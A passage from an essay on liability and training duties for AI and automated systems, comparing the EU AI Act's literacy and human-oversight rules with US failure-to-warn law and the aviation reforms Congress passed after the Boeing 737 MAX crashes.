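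The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, allows courts to consider instructions when deciding whether a product is defective, and prevents sellers from excluding their liability by contract. However, only individuals can claim compensation, for harm such as injury or damage to private property, so it wouldn't help the wholesaler either.

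### What Congress changed after the 737 MAX crashes

Aviation law imposes requirements before a product reaches its users. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act addressed Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within seconds and its decision to leave MCAS out of their manual.

The law stops the FAA from delegating certification work on safety-critical features to a manufacturer until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour, including pilot responses. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) explains that the law also requires the FAA to update its rules for new versions of existing aircraft. Manufacturers would have to analyse the combined effect of all their changes, including on pilot training. Boeing could then no longer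 present MCAS as a small addition to an old function without considering what else had changed.

A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how the system can fail. The pilots' manuals must describe the system and explain what to do if it goes wrong. These rules would have required Boeing to keep MCAS in the manual. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks them faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the same amount Boeing had risked per aircraft in its Southwest contract. A fine of that size would matter little to Boeing, but the FAA can also refuse to certify an aircraft.

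The FAA was slow to carry out the law. The Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff reported in December 2021 that the agency had missed several deadlines, including one for reviewing whether it had enough engineers. The FAA's Seattle office had 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing engineers who did certification work on the agency's behalf, or about 60 each. An understaffed agency may have to accept a manufacturer's assumptions even when the law requires it to check them.

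Congress also relaxed a part of the law that required new airliners to have a modern system for alerting the crew to problems after December 2022. Boeing had not yet certified two further versions of the MAX, and argued that pilots would be safer if all versions had similar cockpits. Congress exempted the two versions in December 2022, on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX family. Boeing's argument may have been right, but it closely resembled the one its managers had made for limiting MAX training.

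### Who decides, who pays and what has changed

| | EU AI Act | US failure to warn | US aviation law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether training is adequate | The deployer, subject to later checks by a regulator | A judge or jury, after an injury | The FAA, before airlines fly the aircraft |
| Who pays for training | Usually the deployer | Whoever provides it | Usually the airline |
| What the seller risks | Fines | Damages | Fines, or no permission to sell |
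| Evidence of changed conduct | Almost none yet | Hard to separate from other causes | New duties, but slow implementation |

Under the AI Act, the deployer usually pays for training, so a duty to train does not remove the vendor's incentive to understate the need for it. A duty to disclose affects the vendor more directly, provided that regulators check the disclosures.

The AI Act's enforcement will also differ between companies. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office supervises the system and can fine the company for breaking any part of the Act that applies to it. National authorities supervise most other companies, and National Law Review reports that national law determines the penalties for breaching the literacy duty. Fines from the AI Office go to the EU budget, so they may deter a vendor but don't compensate people its product has harmed.

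Boeing's behaviour isn't good evidence that the 2020 law worked, because the company recommended simulator training 11 months before Congress passed the law, when the crashes and the grounding had already changed its incentives. *Taylor* is equally hard to credit with making robotic surgery safer, because surgeons were gaining experience and the robots were improving anyway.

Researchers could test whether the AI Act's literacy duty works by comparing how many planted errors staff catch at similar companies inside and outside the EU. A rise in the number of courses companies buy would not show whether their staff catch more errors.

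### Training as a formality

Companies can satisfy a training rule without making anyone better at supervising AI. Under the original Article 4, the European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* advised that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient", but it also said companies could keep an internal record of training and needed no certificate. Such a record can show that a clerk attended a course, but not that she would question a new bank account number. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* repeats the Commission's advice, although Provimedia sells training with a certificate.

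Some companies apparently do even less to prepare for Article 26. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a practitioner's account of teams that point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart may show who is in charge of an AI system, but not whether that person understands it or has time to check its work. This is one person's observation, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

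The European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* page describes a public collection of companies' AI literacy practices and warns that copying them doesn't guarantee compliance. The warning discourages companies from treating the collection as a checklist, but it also leaves small firms unsure what would be enough, and they may well buy a certificate.

Training can also shift blame from the vendor to the user. Once the deployer has had to appoint a competent person, the vendor can argue that any mistake that person missed was their fault. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An office worker who has taken a course but has to approve 40 requests a day could easily end up in this position.

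A deployer may also blame the person overseeing the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes one expert who says that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about AI once somebody is watching it.

Article 14 of the AI Act offers some protection because it requires vendors to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively, however well the deployer trains them. But a vendor is allowed to rely on measures that the deployer carries out, and could use this to leave most of the work to the user. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that vendors will treat the rule on automation bias as a duty only to tell users that the bias exists. They argue that regulators should instead require measures that reduce it, and that technical standards should draw on current research. A vendor would then have to test its warnings and controls on the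 kind of people who will use the product. If those people still missed serious errors, the vendor couldn't defend itself with a record of their training.
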